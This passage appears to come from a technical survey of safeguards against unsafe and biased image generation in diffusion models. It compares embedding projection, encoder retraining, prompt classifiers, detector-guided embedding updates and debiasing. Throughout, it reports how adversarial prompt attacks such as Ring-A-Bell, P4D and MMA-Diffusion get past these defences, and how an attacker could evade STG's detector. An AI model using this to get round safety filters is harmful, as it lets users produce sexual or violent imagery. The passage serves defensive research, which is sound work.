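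The Ring-A-Bell figure may not be reliable. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* tested SAFREE on the closely related v1.5 and measured an attack success rate of 76.6% on Ring-A-Bell prompts. Its figures for P4D (48.9%) and MMA-Diffusion (41.2%) are much closer to the original ones. Different prompt selections and detector settings could account for some of the difference, but a 65-point gap on Ring-A-Bell makes it hard to say how well SAFREE resists this attack.

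### Editing every row of the prompt

SAFREE's test compares the tokens of a prompt with one another. If an adversarial prompt spreads its meaning evenly across its tokens, none stands out and the filter does not change the prompt. Ordinary prompts also spread their meaning over several rows of the embedding. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) encoded a prompt containing "naked", removed that word's row, and still got sexual content from v1.4.

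For this reason Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, edit all rows of every prompt. They had a language model write pairs of unsafe and safe concepts for the seven I2P categories, and put them into templates to get prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". They then trained linear classifiers to tell the categories of unsafe prompts apart, and combined the results into one direction w_c for each category c. With X as the whole text embedding and λ as the strength, the projection is

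X′ = X − λ Σ_c (X w_c) w_cᵀ

This version does not correct for overlap between the directions. The software next rescales X′ to the length of X, because projection shortens it. It then shifts the embedding away from unsafe prompts by the mean difference between the unsafe and safe prompts in the pairs. Finally, it limits the total change to 10% of the length of X.

That limit can undo much of the projection. In the example above, (3.2, −2.4) has length 4 and x had length 5, so rescaling gives (4, −3). If the shift subtracts (0.6, 0.8), the result is (3.4, −3.8), which is 4.1 away from x. The limit is 0.5, so the software shortens the whole move and ends at about (4.8, −0.5). This lowers the unsafe component from 3 to only 2.5, while the projection alone would have lowered it to zero.

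Real embeddings probably have a much smaller unsafe share than this, but the limit still affected the test results. When Tan and colleagues raised the limit, protection improved from 68% to 93% and FID worsened from 15.4 to 27.7, with no sign of levelling off. Raising λ beyond 0.6 made almost no difference. They take this to mean that the method had already suppressed the dominant unsafe meaning, but the limit on the total change would produce the same plateau.

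The protection figures are defence success rates, which Tan and colleagues define as the relative fall in the number of unsafe images. On v1.5, with a vision-language model as the judge, DTVI averaged 94.4% on four sets of sexual prompts and 62.4% on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts. But DTVI also suppresses unsafe features inside the denoiser, and this second stage contributes more of the protection than editing the text embedding. On three of the sets, editing the text embedding alone averaged 54.2%, editing the denoiser's features alone 77.6%, and both together 93.0%. For P4D, editing the text embedding alone achieved only 27.0%.

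The text stage also causes most of the damage to ordinary images. On COCO captions, the LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.40 with the text stage alone, 0.26 with the denoiser stage alone and 0.43 with both. SafeRedir, a competing method that edits only the prompts it classifies as unsafe, had a distance of 0.10 and still averaged 89.2% on the four sexual sets. Tan and colleagues accept the extra damage because a selective method gives no protection when it misses an unsafe prompt.

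### Retraining the encoder

An encoder can also learn to treat unsafe prompts differently, in which case generation takes no longer than before. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain CLIP's text encoder with a loss that has one term for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts:

L = mean ‖E′(p_safe) − E(p_safe)‖ + 0.2 × mean |cos(E′(p_unsafe), E(p_unsafe))|

E is the original encoder and E′ the retrained one. The safe term grows when a harmless prompt's embedding moves. The unsafe term is smallest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt is at right angles to the old one. The loss only pushes the unsafe prompt's embedding away from its old direction and doesn't specify where it should end up. Training does not use the denoiser.

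The training data are 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a website where users share prompts and images. Hu and colleagues tested the result on four sets of human-written or captioned unsafe prompts and on three kinds of adversarial prompts. In v1.4, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found fell by between 98.4% and 100% on all of them. Harmless images changed less than with six other safeguards, with an LPIPS distance of about 0.21, compared with about 0.50 for the next best method, ESD. All the unsafe test sets concern sexual content, so the results don't show whether the method would work for violence or hate.

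Hu and colleagues chose the cosine for the unsafe term after comparing the effects of rotating an embedding without changing its length and lengthening it without changing its direction. Both changes had the same size limit. At a limit of 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the detected nudity and lengthening removed 35.7%. This fits how cross-attention works, since lengthening a row of the embedding lengthens its value vector but doesn't change the vector's direction.

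The finding that harm depends more on an embedding's direction than on its length is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that this is specific to harm. Rotating an embedding far enough makes it describe a different picture, and most different pictures contain no nudity. Changing either direction or length also altered harmless images considerably. Hu and colleagues only made embeddings longer, so the effect of shortening them remains open.

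Ahn and Jung (NeurIPS 2025) assign each unsafe prompt a target embedding. Their method, DES, uses 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, DES selects the safe prompt whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to it. DES then subtracts a multiple of the "nudity" embedding from that safe embedding to get the target, because even these very dissimilar safe embeddings turned out to point slightly towards "nudity". Training moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts to their targets, keeps those of safe prompts near their original positions, and moves that of the word "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt.

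The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed before and after DES on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the newer FLUX.1. SneakyPrompt is an attack that swaps words in a prompt by trial and error.

| Adversarial prompts | v1.5 | v1.5 with DES | FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 with DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 45.16 | 0.00 | 37.10 | 8.06 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.93 | 0.40 | 36.40 | 6.60 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13 | 0.93 | 88.79 | 11.21 |
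| P4D | 94.93 | 0.74 | 63.24 | 9.56 |
| Average | 78.04 | 0.52 | 56.38 | 8.86 |

Ahn and Jung's abstract gives 9.47% for FLUX.1, slightly more than the average of the four sets. On either figure, about one in six of the attacks that worked on FLUX.1 still works after DES, compared with one in 150 on v1.5. Ahn and Jung retrained FLUX.1's two encoders, CLIP and T5, separately, and an unsafe meaning that survives in either one can still reach the denoiser. Also, T5 learned from text alone, so its embeddings may be less neatly organised around what an image shows. Retraining one encoder at a time and testing after each would help distinguish these explanations.

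The figures in the table come from prompts that attackers prepared without access to the protected model. When attackers had full access, the strongest attack on v1.5, UnlearnDiffAtk, still succeeded 18.3% of the time, down from 95.8%.

On harmless captions, DES lowered the CLIP score from 26.46 to 25.52 and improved FID from 16.57 to 15.44. The better FID isn't much reassurance, because Yousaf and colleagues found with another retrained encoder that FID can improve even when images lose detail. Average scores may also miss damage concentrated in certain prompts. DES deliberately lets safe prompts move more the closer they are to "nudity", which would affect prompts about swimming, breastfeeding or classical sculpture more than COCO's street scenes and kitchens. A prompt that counts as unsafe also loses its harmless content, because DES moves it toward the least similar safe prompt available.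 In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox.

### Recognising unsafe prompts first

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the text encoder unchanged and adds a small three-layer classifier after it. The classifier's only input is the end token's embedding, 768 numbers that in CLIP summarise the whole prompt. Its output is a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go to the denoiser unchanged.

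For the rest, the software searches for words to remove. It ranks the tokens by how much the score improves without them, then tries combinations, keeping the six most promising at each stage. It looks for a shortened prompt that scores at least 0.8 and whose end-token row has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the original. The user then gets an image generated from the shortened prompt instead of a refusal.

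Qi and colleagues collected 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 unsafe prompts in ordinary language and 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, and trained the classifier on about 80% of them. It missed 5.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P, 2.8% of SneakyPrompt's and 0.5% of P4D's, none of which were in the training data. Correcting the prompts was harder than recognising them. The classifier caught nearly every P4D prompt, but after the search NudeNet detected only 83% less nudity for both I2P and P4D.

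The method seems to have little effect on harmless prompts. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.15% of 2,000 COCO captions, and the CLIP score stayed at 28.41. However, its results on I2P suggest that it may flag many harmless prompts there. It flagged 98.6% of the non-sexual I2P prompts, and Qi and colleagues count all of these as successes, yet only 39% of the images that v1.4 makes from I2P are inappropriate. Hu and colleagues, whose tests concern sexual content, had GPT-4o sort the I2P prompts and kept only 229 as unsafe.

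The classifier may therefore have learned a difference in style. Its harmless examples are plain captions, while many of the unsafe ones read like hobby artists' prompts, with names of painters and websites. Harmless prompts written like this, such as the safe Civitai prompts that Hu and colleagues used, would be a better test of false alarms than COCO.

Qi and colleagues also tried to defeat their own classifier by optimising P4D prompts against the classifier and the image model at once. At most 1.84% of the prompts both escaped detection and produced nudity. Prompts that escaped detection had usually lost their harmful meaning during optimisation.

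### Whether a flat boundary is enough

Projection and shifts along a fixed direction work best if a flat boundary separates safe from unsafe prompts. In two dimensions this boundary is a straight line, and in 768 dimensions it is the set of points x where w·x equals some constant. Tan and colleagues state that CLIP's embeddings have this property, but they cite the original CLIP paper instead of testing it. Their classifiers don't test it either, because they only distinguish between types of unsafe prompts, such as sexual and violent ones, and are never given safe prompts.

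The classifier in SafeGuider separates unsafe prompts from harmless captions, but it is a three-layer network that can draw a curved boundary, so its success doesn't show that a flat boundary would work. Qi and colleagues also measured large differences between the embeddings of harmless and adversarial prompts, but two groups can differ greatly on average and still not be separable by a flat boundary. A simple direct test would be to train a linear classifier on the same rows and compare its errors with those of the network.

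Ahn and Jung's measurements are mildly encouraging. Before DES, adversarial prompts had a positive cosine similarity to "nudity", even those that look like nonsense to a reader, so a single direction captures something they share with plain unsafe prompts. But many safe prompts also had a positive similarity. A boundary along this direction would have to be set at the right distance from zero, and could still misclassify safe and unsafe prompts near it.

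Projection can fail even when a flat boundary perfectly separates safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose safe prompts cluster around (0, 0) and unsafe ones around (4, 2), so that a vertical line at x = 2 separates them. Removing the first coordinate from every embedding eliminates that separation, but the second coordinate is still around 0 for safe prompts and 2 for unsafe ones, and the denoiser can use this difference.

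Tu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They had GPT-4 write sentences about nudity, collected 4,769 token embeddings from them, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of those embeddings. They then removed the strongest of these directions from every row of each prompt's embedding. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts without any correction, 314 after they removed one direction, 243 after three, 84 after five and 62 after nine. Removing more directions also made ordinary images slightly worse, with FID rising from 13.52 for one direction to 14.21 for nine. So nudity occupies several directions in CLIP's embedding space, and the later ones overlap more with harmless content.

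Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, prove a bound that makes clear what kind of separation matters:

R(unsafe) ≤ R(safe) + ½ d

R is the probability that a prompt of the given type produces the unwanted concept. For each classifier in a chosen family, take the share of unsafe prompts it flags and the share of safe prompts it flags; ½ d is the largest gap between these shares that any of the classifiers achieves. If safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 15% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, so unsafe prompts can produce nudity at most 11% of the time.

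The bound holds only if the family includes classifiers that flag every embedding from which the denoiser is likely to generate the concept. Nothing suggests that a linear boundary separates these embeddings from the rest, so making safe and unsafe prompts indistinguishable to linear classifiers is not enough. The bound also covers only the kinds of prompts used in the comparison, and attackers look for other kinds.

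TEA implements the idea by training the encoder against a neural network that is trained to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts. Each unsafe prompt is paired with a safe counterpart, such as "a woman in summer dress in garden" for "a topless woman in garden", so TEA should preserve the harmless part of the request better than DES does. Training takes seconds. It also removes the difference that a classifier like SafeGuider's relies on, so combining the two methods would probably require running the classifier on the original encoder.

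### Harms that nobody listed

All of these methods start from a predefined list of unsafe words or prompts. A SAFREE subspace made from phrases about nudity won't necessarily capture violence. Some of the broader claims also rely on lists that cover the same categories as the test. DTVI takes its categories from I2P, and SafeGuider's unsafe training prompts cover the same seven themes, so SafeGuider's "out-of-domain" tests use new prompts but no new types of harm.

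DES provides the best evidence on this point. Ahn and Jung added 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal activity to their sexual ones, replaced the word "nudity" in the last part of the loss with "nudity, blood, politics", and tested v1.5 on other I2P categories as well. The share of images Q16 flagged fell from 35.8% to 0.5% for self-harm, from 20.4% to 0.9% for hate and from 41.4% to 3.3% for shocking images. Retraining can thus reduce harms that have no category of their own in the training data, at least when they are similar to harms that do. For example, blood and injury appear in many violent, shocking and self-harm prompts. A harm without that similarity, such as a forged identity document or a humiliating picture of a real politician, would be a harder test.

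Extending coverage from sexual content alone to the extra categories also worsened prompt alignment and image quality. The CLIP score fell from 25.52 to 24.90, and FID rose from 15.44 to 19.10.

Lists can include too much as well. Tu and colleagues' sentences about nudity include one about a shirtless man jogging past a café and another about a sculpture that shows a woman's breast. Removing the directions that these sentences share could make the model generate all swimmers with shirts on, which would count as an improvement if harm is measured by the number of exposed body parts.

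### Newer text encoders

SAFREE needs no retraining for a new model, and it cut unsafe images by 48% on SDXL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3. Its weakest result on Stable Diffusion 3 was for Ring-A-Bell, where the attack success rate fell only from 64.6% to 43.0%. SafeText lowered the nudity count by at least 90% on SDXL and four other models, but it changed harmless images more than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with LPIPS distances of up to 0.34. Tu and colleagues show that their method works on example prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but give no counts for that model.

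Recognising unsafe prompts seems to transfer to other models more easily than moving them. For FLUX.1, Qi and colleagues reused their classifier for the CLIP encoder and trained a new one for T5, after compressing T5's rows from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. They missed 6.4% of sexual I2P prompts, compared with 5.5% on v1.4. DES, by contrast, leaves far more successful attacks on FLUX.1 than on v1.5. Retraining may still catch up, because in August 2026 Farashah and colleagues reported the lowest attack success rate among the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses T5.

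The text encoder's size can be a practical obstacle. Ahn and Jung needed 45 seconds for each pass through the training data with v1.5's CLIP encoder and 160 minutes with T5, partly because T5 did not fit in their graphics cards' memory. Some recent image models use a large language model as their text encoder. Results for CLIP and T5 may not carry over to these models, since a language model can infer an unsafe meaning from an indirect description that contains none of the listed words. Directions and classifiers made for CLIP won't fit a language model's embeddings, so each method would need at least new unsafe vectors, and most would need retraining.

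## Adjusting the embedding while the image forms

The text corrections described so far change the embedding without considering the image. This is a weakness with collections like I2P, where most prompts contain no offensive word and the harm only appears in the image. At NeurIPS 2025, Na and colleagues presented Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), which estimates the finished image during denoising, has a detector score it, and changes the embedding to improve the score. The method needs no training, but it needs a detector for the target harm.

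### One step of the method

At step t the software has a noisy latent image z_t and the embedding c. Detectors work on ordinary pictures, so they can't judge z_t directly. However, the denoiser has just predicted the noise in z_t, and removing all of it at once gives an estimate of the finished image:

x̂ = ( z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ) / √α_t

α_t again describes how much of the original image is left. For example, if one number in the grid is 0.9, its predicted noise is 0.5, and α_t is 0.64, then the estimate is (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.75.

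The autoencoder's decoder turns x̂ into pixels, and the detector gives it a safety score g, where higher is safer. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, Na and colleagues use CLIP. There, g is minus the similarity between the image and the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". The software then updates the embedding:

c ← c + ρ ∇_c g

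The gradient ∇_c g has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives how fast the score rises as that number increases. Adding a multiple of the gradient therefore moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score fastest. The denoiser uses the new embedding for the actual denoising step, and the next update starts from that embedding.

Three settings control the process:

- ρ is the size of the update. Larger values give more protection and change the picture more.
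- τ is a threshold. The software updates the embedding only if the unsafe score, −g, is at least τ, so it leaves pictures alone when the detector finds nothing wrong.
- γ is the share of denoising steps at which updates are allowed, counted around the middle of the process. For 50 steps and γ = 0.8, the paper's text gives steps 5 to 45, but its pseudo-code gives steps 10 to 40.

STG adapts an earlier method for making images match their prompts better. Na, Park and colleagues (2025) developed that method in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* because different denoising steps affect the image in different ways, and one fixed embedding may not suit them all. Their method starts each update from the original embedding and never moves more than ρ away from it. In STG's pseudo-code, the updates add up, and nothing limits the total change.

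The estimate x̂ is an average of all the finished images that could still develop from z_t. Early in the process these images differ a lot, so the average is blurred. If half of them showed a nude and half a landscape, the detector might recognise neither in the blend. Na and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the score is at most L × m, where L is the fastest rate at which the detector's score can change with the image, and m is the average distance between the possible finished images and their mean. As denoising proceeds, m shrinks, so the score is least reliable at the start, when the content of the picture is easiest to change.

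### How the new embedding moves the picture

Na and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes what an update does to the picture. Let q(z_t | c) be the probability of the noisy image z_t given the embedding c. The denoiser's prediction indicates the direction in which log q rises fastest. With the updated embedding, this direction is

∇_z log q(z_t | c + ρ∇_c g) = ∇_z log q(z_t | c) + ρ ∇_z [ ∇_c g · ∇_c log q(z_t | c) ] + terms of order ρ²

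The first term on the right is the direction for the original prompt. The second contains the product of two gradients, one for making the finished picture safer by changing the embedding, and one for making the embedding fit the current noisy picture better. The product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. STG therefore steers towards pictures that the model could plausibly have made from a safer prompt, which should help to keep them realistic.

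This is an approximation for small ρ, and it doesn't guarantee a safe picture. The formula also differs slightly from the algorithm because its left side includes how a change in z_t would affect the updated embedding, while the software holds that embedding fixed when it runs the denoiser.

A comparison by Na and colleagues supports the idea that working through the embedding protects image quality. They tested STG against a variant that uses the same safety score but adjusts the noisy image directly. On COCO captions, with both set to remove nudity, STG had an FID of 22.00 and a CLIP score of 31.14, while the variant had 26.90 and 29.97. The unmodified model had 23.22 and 31.96.

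### What a fixed shift cannot do

Na and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which an "image" is a point in the plane. For an embedding c, the model generates points from a normal distribution with mean c and variance 1 in each direction. The probability that a point is safe is highest at (1, 2) and is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from (1, 2). The prompt's embedding is c = (1, 0).

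The ideal safeguard would generate points as the model does but keep only the safe ones. Multiplying the two bell-shaped curves gives the distribution of these points. Its mean is (1, 1), halfway between the prompt and the safe centre, and its variance is ½. It is narrower than the original because its points must be likely under both curves.

The paper doesn't compare STG with a fixed direction vector, but the example shows what such a vector would do. Adding (0, 1) to the embedding moves the mean to (1, 1), as required. The variance stays at 1, as it does for every embedding in this model. About 16% of the points then have a second coordinate below 0, compared with 8% in the ideal distribution. A larger shift would reduce that share but move the mean past (1, 1).

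STG's shift depends on the point that is forming, so it can change the variance as well. The gradient leads from the estimated finished point towards (1, 2). STG pulls a point heading for (1, 0) up, pulls one heading for (1, 3) down, and leaves one heading for (1, 2) alone. This brings the points closer together, though not necessarily to a variance of exactly ½. The strength of the pull is proportional to r · exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the safe centre. This is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.27 at 2 and 0.03 at 3, so the points furthest from the safe centre get almost no correction.

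In a real image model, the variety of images can change with the embedding, so a fixed shift is less limited than in this example. But it still applies the same correction to two images generated from the same prompt, even if only one is turning out to be harmful.

Na and colleagues use the example to compare STG with pushing the point directly. The direct push worked well when the safety score was exactly proportional to the true probability of being safe. When they used a score that ranked points in the same order but fell off differently, the direct push distorted the results, and STG was affected less. This robustness is useful because real detectors rarely output accurate probabilities.

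### Results on adversarial prompts

On v1.4, NudeNet classified only 8% of the images from the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts as safe without a safeguard. STG raised this share to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings, compared with 76% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 36% for SAFREE. Na and colleagues attribute SAFREE's low result to a harder set of Ring-A-Bell prompts than the one in SAFREE's own tests. STG also kept images closer to the originals than Safe Latent Diffusion did, with similarity scores (1 minus the LPIPS distance) of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.65.

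Na and colleagues tested newer models on the 250 violence prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the strongest setting they report for each model. LCM is a fast model that needs only four denoising steps, and PixArt-α uses T5 as its only text encoder.

| Model | Judged safe without STG | Judged safe with STG | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
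| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SDXL | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LCM | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| PixArt-α | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Some loss of similarity is unavoidable because the violence has to be removed. A weaker setting on FLUX kept the similarity at 0.85, but GPT-4o judged only 28% of the images safe. At the strongest setting, 30% of the FLUX images were still harmful.

Results for harmless prompts worsened only slightly because their images seldom reach the threshold. On COCO captions, the strongest setting on FLUX raised FID from 56.58 to 57.77 and lowered the CLIP score from 32.67 to 32.00.

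The results for FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α are encouraging because all three use T5, for which projection and retraining had worked less well. STG uses the gradient to find which numbers in the embedding to change for each image, so it doesn't require knowing where violence lies in T5's embedding space.

STG is also easy to adapt to a new target. To remove Van Gogh's style, Na and colleagues defined g as the image's CLIP similarity to "art" minus its similarity to the painter's name. GPT-4o then attributed 30% of the images from Van Gogh prompts to him, down from 100%, while its accuracy for four other artists fell only from 89% to 85%.

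The main drawback is memory use, because the software must store the intermediate results of the denoiser, the decoder and the detector to compute the gradient. For a batch of four images on v1.4, memory use rose from 8.2 GB to 45.4 GB, and generation time rose from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds. Half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, reduced memory use to 22.8 GB and generation time to between 14.0 and 35.0 seconds, with almost no loss of protection.

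*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds feedback from the image to an existing safeguard, SAFREE. At each denoising step, it compares the unsafe and harmless parts of the denoiser's predictions, so it doesn't need a separate image detector. It then applies a strong correction or a milder one that protects the rest of the prompt, or it uses SAFREE alone. On v1.4, the attack success rate for nudity fell from 27.8% to 2.5% on Ring-A-Bell and from 60.1% to 16.7% on MMA-Diffusion, while FID improved from 25.29 to 20.95.

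### Dependence on the detector

STG can only correct what its detector detects. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, tested it on FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX, with eight denoising steps. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, the attack success rate fell from 82.4% to 48.8%. On the nudity prompts, it didn't fall (64.6% without STG and 65.8% with it). Choi and Yoon explain that STG skips the update when NudeNet finds no nudity in the estimated image, leaving the result the same as it would be without STG.

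NudeNet found nudity in many of the finished images, so it probably missed the nudity in the blurred estimates. CLIP gives every image, even a blurred one, a similarity score, which may be why STG worked better for violence. Na and colleagues tested only violence on FLUX, so their results don't conflict with the failure on nudity.

The small number of steps may also have contributed. On a version of FLUX that needs only four steps, STG reduced the success rate of violence attacks only from 80.8% to 76.0%. On LCM, which also uses four steps, Na and colleagues raised the share of safe images to 80%, but the images changed a great deal. Choi and Yoon chose their settings to preserve image quality.

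Choi and Yoon's method uses a detector's gradient to change the denoiser's output and leaves the embedding unchanged. It reduced the success rate of nudity attacks on FLUX.1-lite to 26.6%, but only to 58.2% when they left the first of the eight steps uncorrected. With so few steps, the correction apparently has to start immediately, even though the detector has the least information then.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Farashah and colleagues ran two detectors on the same images, generated by FLUX.1-dev from MMA-Diffusion prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9% as nudity, while LlavaGuard, a model that judges the whole image against a safety policy, rated 11.5% unsafe. In examples they examined after applying TEA, NudeNet had flagged the shoulders, midriffs and upper chests of clothed people. Such errors only distort the figures in an evaluation, but in STG they also trigger changes to harmless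 images.

Detectors also miss real nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that its nudity detector was right for only 68% to 73% of images chosen for their easily visible nudity. On simpler generated images, it still missed 11.94%.

A method may look more effective than it is when the same detector guides it and judges its results. STG raises NudeNet's score directly, so it could avoid NudeNet's detections without removing all the nudity. Na and colleagues therefore repeated the nudity evaluation with another classifier, from Falconsai. The figures shifted somewhat, but STG still protected better than the other methods at similar levels of image change. Choi and Yoon avoid this problem in their main tests by guiding with one detector and judging with another.

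Finally, each detector covers only certain harms, so a nudity detector won't stop violence. Combining several detectors takes more computation. Na and colleagues also warn that attackers could target the detector. An attacker who knows which detector STG uses could look for prompts that produce harmful images the detector misses, and STG would then leave the embedding unchanged.

### Changing only the unsafe part of the picture

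Updating the embedding affects the whole image, even if only a small part is harmful. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits the change to the harmful part. It leaves the text embedding and the denoiser's weights unchanged and adds small trained modules next to the cross-attention layers.

The first module produces a risk map with a value between 0 and 1 for each location. To do this, it compares the denoiser's image features with a few learned vectors that represent unsafe concepts. Ten images per concept, with the relevant regions marked, are enough to train the module. To keep the map stable, the software mixes 70% of the new map with 30% of the previous one at each step.

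The second module computes another cross-attention output from the same text embedding, but with its own key and value matrices. Zhang and colleagues train these matrices on pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, so that they favour the safe one. If Z is the ordinary output, Z′ the safer one and M the risk map, the layer passes on

Z_new = Z · (1 − M) + Z′ · M

The layer's output is unchanged where M is 0, and is a mix of 10% ordinary output and 90% safer output where M is 0.9.

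On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, NudeNet detections fell from 586 to 55, compared with 111 for MACE, the best competing method. The CLIP score hardly changed, from 31.65 to 31.54. When Zhang and colleagues applied the safer output to the whole picture, detections fell slightly more, to 48, but the CLIP score dropped to 30.53 and FID rose from 12.14 to 20.69. The risk map therefore preserved much more of the picture with little loss of safety.

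SafeCtrl has the same timing problem as STG. Its maps become reliable only in the later, less noisy steps, so Zhang and colleagues apply the correction mainly then, when the image's outlines already exist. A correction this late may be enough to put clothes on a person, but probably not to change what is happening in a violent scene.

The evidence is also narrower than for STG. Zhang and colleagues measured the maps' accuracy on cars, horses and faces, because no large collection of unsafe images with marked regions exists. They showed only example pictures for weapons and monsters, and reported no tests on adversarial prompts. A risk map is also of little use when harmless parts combine to cause harm, as in many hateful images.

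### A small test on gender

Na and colleagues also tried STG on social bias, using the prompts "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a farmer" on v1.4. They compared each nurse image's CLIP similarity to "a photo of male nurse" with its similarity to "a photo of female nurse", and did the same for farmers. The score g is the negative of the squared difference between the two similarities, so it is highest when the image fits both descriptions equally well. They generated 250 images per setting.

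| Setting | Nurses shown as men | Farmers shown as men |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 98% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 17% | 68% |
| ρ = 1.0 | 23% | 67% |
| ρ = 1.5 | 47% | 61% |

At the strongest setting, the deviation ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for nurses and from 0.97 to 0.22 for farmers, but image quality got worse as ρ increased. The same strength had quite different effects on the two professions, so an operator might have to tune it for each one.

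Na and colleagues point out that the method works on single images and doesn't enforce balance across a group. Each picture scores best when it is equally close to both descriptions, so a person of ambiguous appearance would score better than someone who is clearly a man or a woman. Anyone labeling the ambiguous people as male or female would put some in each group, so the count could be balanced even if few of the pictures clearly show a man or a woman.

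Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, keep this kind of update but first give each image a target gender. The method generates a quick preview for every seed, ranks the previews from male to female using CLIP's scores, and assigns half of them to each gender. During denoising, it adjusts each image's embedding to bring the estimated picture closer to its target, and it adds a term to the loss to preserve the profession.

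On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this lowered a measure of imbalance across six professions from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The labels came from a separate classifier, FairFace, so the evaluation didn't rely on CLIP, which had guided the image generation. Each image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2.

Their experiments also suggest that repeated feedback matters more than a single early correction. In a separate run, the gender imbalance was 0.82 without correction, 0.81 with one early round of updates, 0.29 with updates during denoising and 0.25 with both. However, the early round used a lower learning rate and might have reduced the imbalance more with a higher one. To balance groups, *Debias Anything* (2026) instead computes a fairness term over a whole batch of images as they form.

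## Balancing gender and race through the prompt embedding

Correcting the embedding throughout denoising is slow, and editing it once before denoising starts takes much less computation. One way to edit it is to remove information about gender or race and hope that the denoiser then produces images of every group. The other is to add a chosen group and vary the choice from image to image, as the random draw of learned vectors does. Adding a group has worked better in tests so far, and even methods designed for removal have ended up putting some of the information back.

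### Removing gender from the prompt

Removing a bias direction began with word embeddings in 2016, when language researchers projected out the direction between words such as "he" and "she". *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to CLIP, using the projection formula that SAFREE later used for unsafe phrases.

A few prompts capture the direction of gender only roughly, so they added pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For a prompt with embedding z₀, they look for the z that minimises

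‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/n) Σ (z·a − z·b)²

Here a and b are the embeddings of the two prompts in a pair, and n is the number of pairs. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second pulls it towards a point equally similar to the male and female versions. With a single pair, the solution divides the component of z₀ along a − b by 1 + λ‖a − b‖². A very large λ therefore amounts to ordinary projection, while a smaller λ keeps some of the gender information. For image generation, Chuang and colleagues used only this softer correction because they wanted to balance gender, not erase it.

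Using Stable Diffusion 2.1, they computed the correction from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. On the test professions, the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16. The gender balance of the images changed much less. Their imbalance score, converted into shares, implies that the more common gender made up 79% of the images before the correction and 75% after. When people labelled a smaller set of images, the share fell from 83% to 76%.

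Removing most of the gender information from the embedding does not produce an even mix, because the denoiser still has to depict a person and its own training favours one gender for many professions. *BioPro* (2025) also notes that projection makes the favoured gender less likely but can leave it more likely than the other. It therefore uses two matrices, one that moves female prompts towards male ones and one that does the reverse, which amounts to adding a gender.

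### What FairImagen removes

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines removing demographic information from the prompt embedding with a random push towards a group. The removal step uses a variant of principal component analysis (PCA). Standard PCA compresses data by keeping only the directions along which the data vary most. The variant, from *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023), keeps as much variation as it can without keeping differences between the averages of demographic groups.

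Suppose prompts vary along three perpendicular directions, with a variance of 9 for profession, 4 for gender and 1 for background. If PCA can keep only two directions, it keeps profession and gender, whereas fair PCA drops gender and keeps profession and background.

Ideally, no classifier could predict from the compressed data which group a prompt belongs to. Kleindessner and colleagues show that a linear projection can't always achieve this, so they only require all groups to have the same average. Linear classifiers then can't predict the group, but a nonlinear one still could, for example if male prompts all lay close to the average and female prompts were scattered widely around it. As with unsafe prompts, the denoiser may still use information that a linear classifier can't detect.

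FairImagen computes its projection from a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer". It averages the token rows of each prompt into one vector, the pooled embedding, and then looks for the matrix P that minimises

−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖², with PᵀP = I

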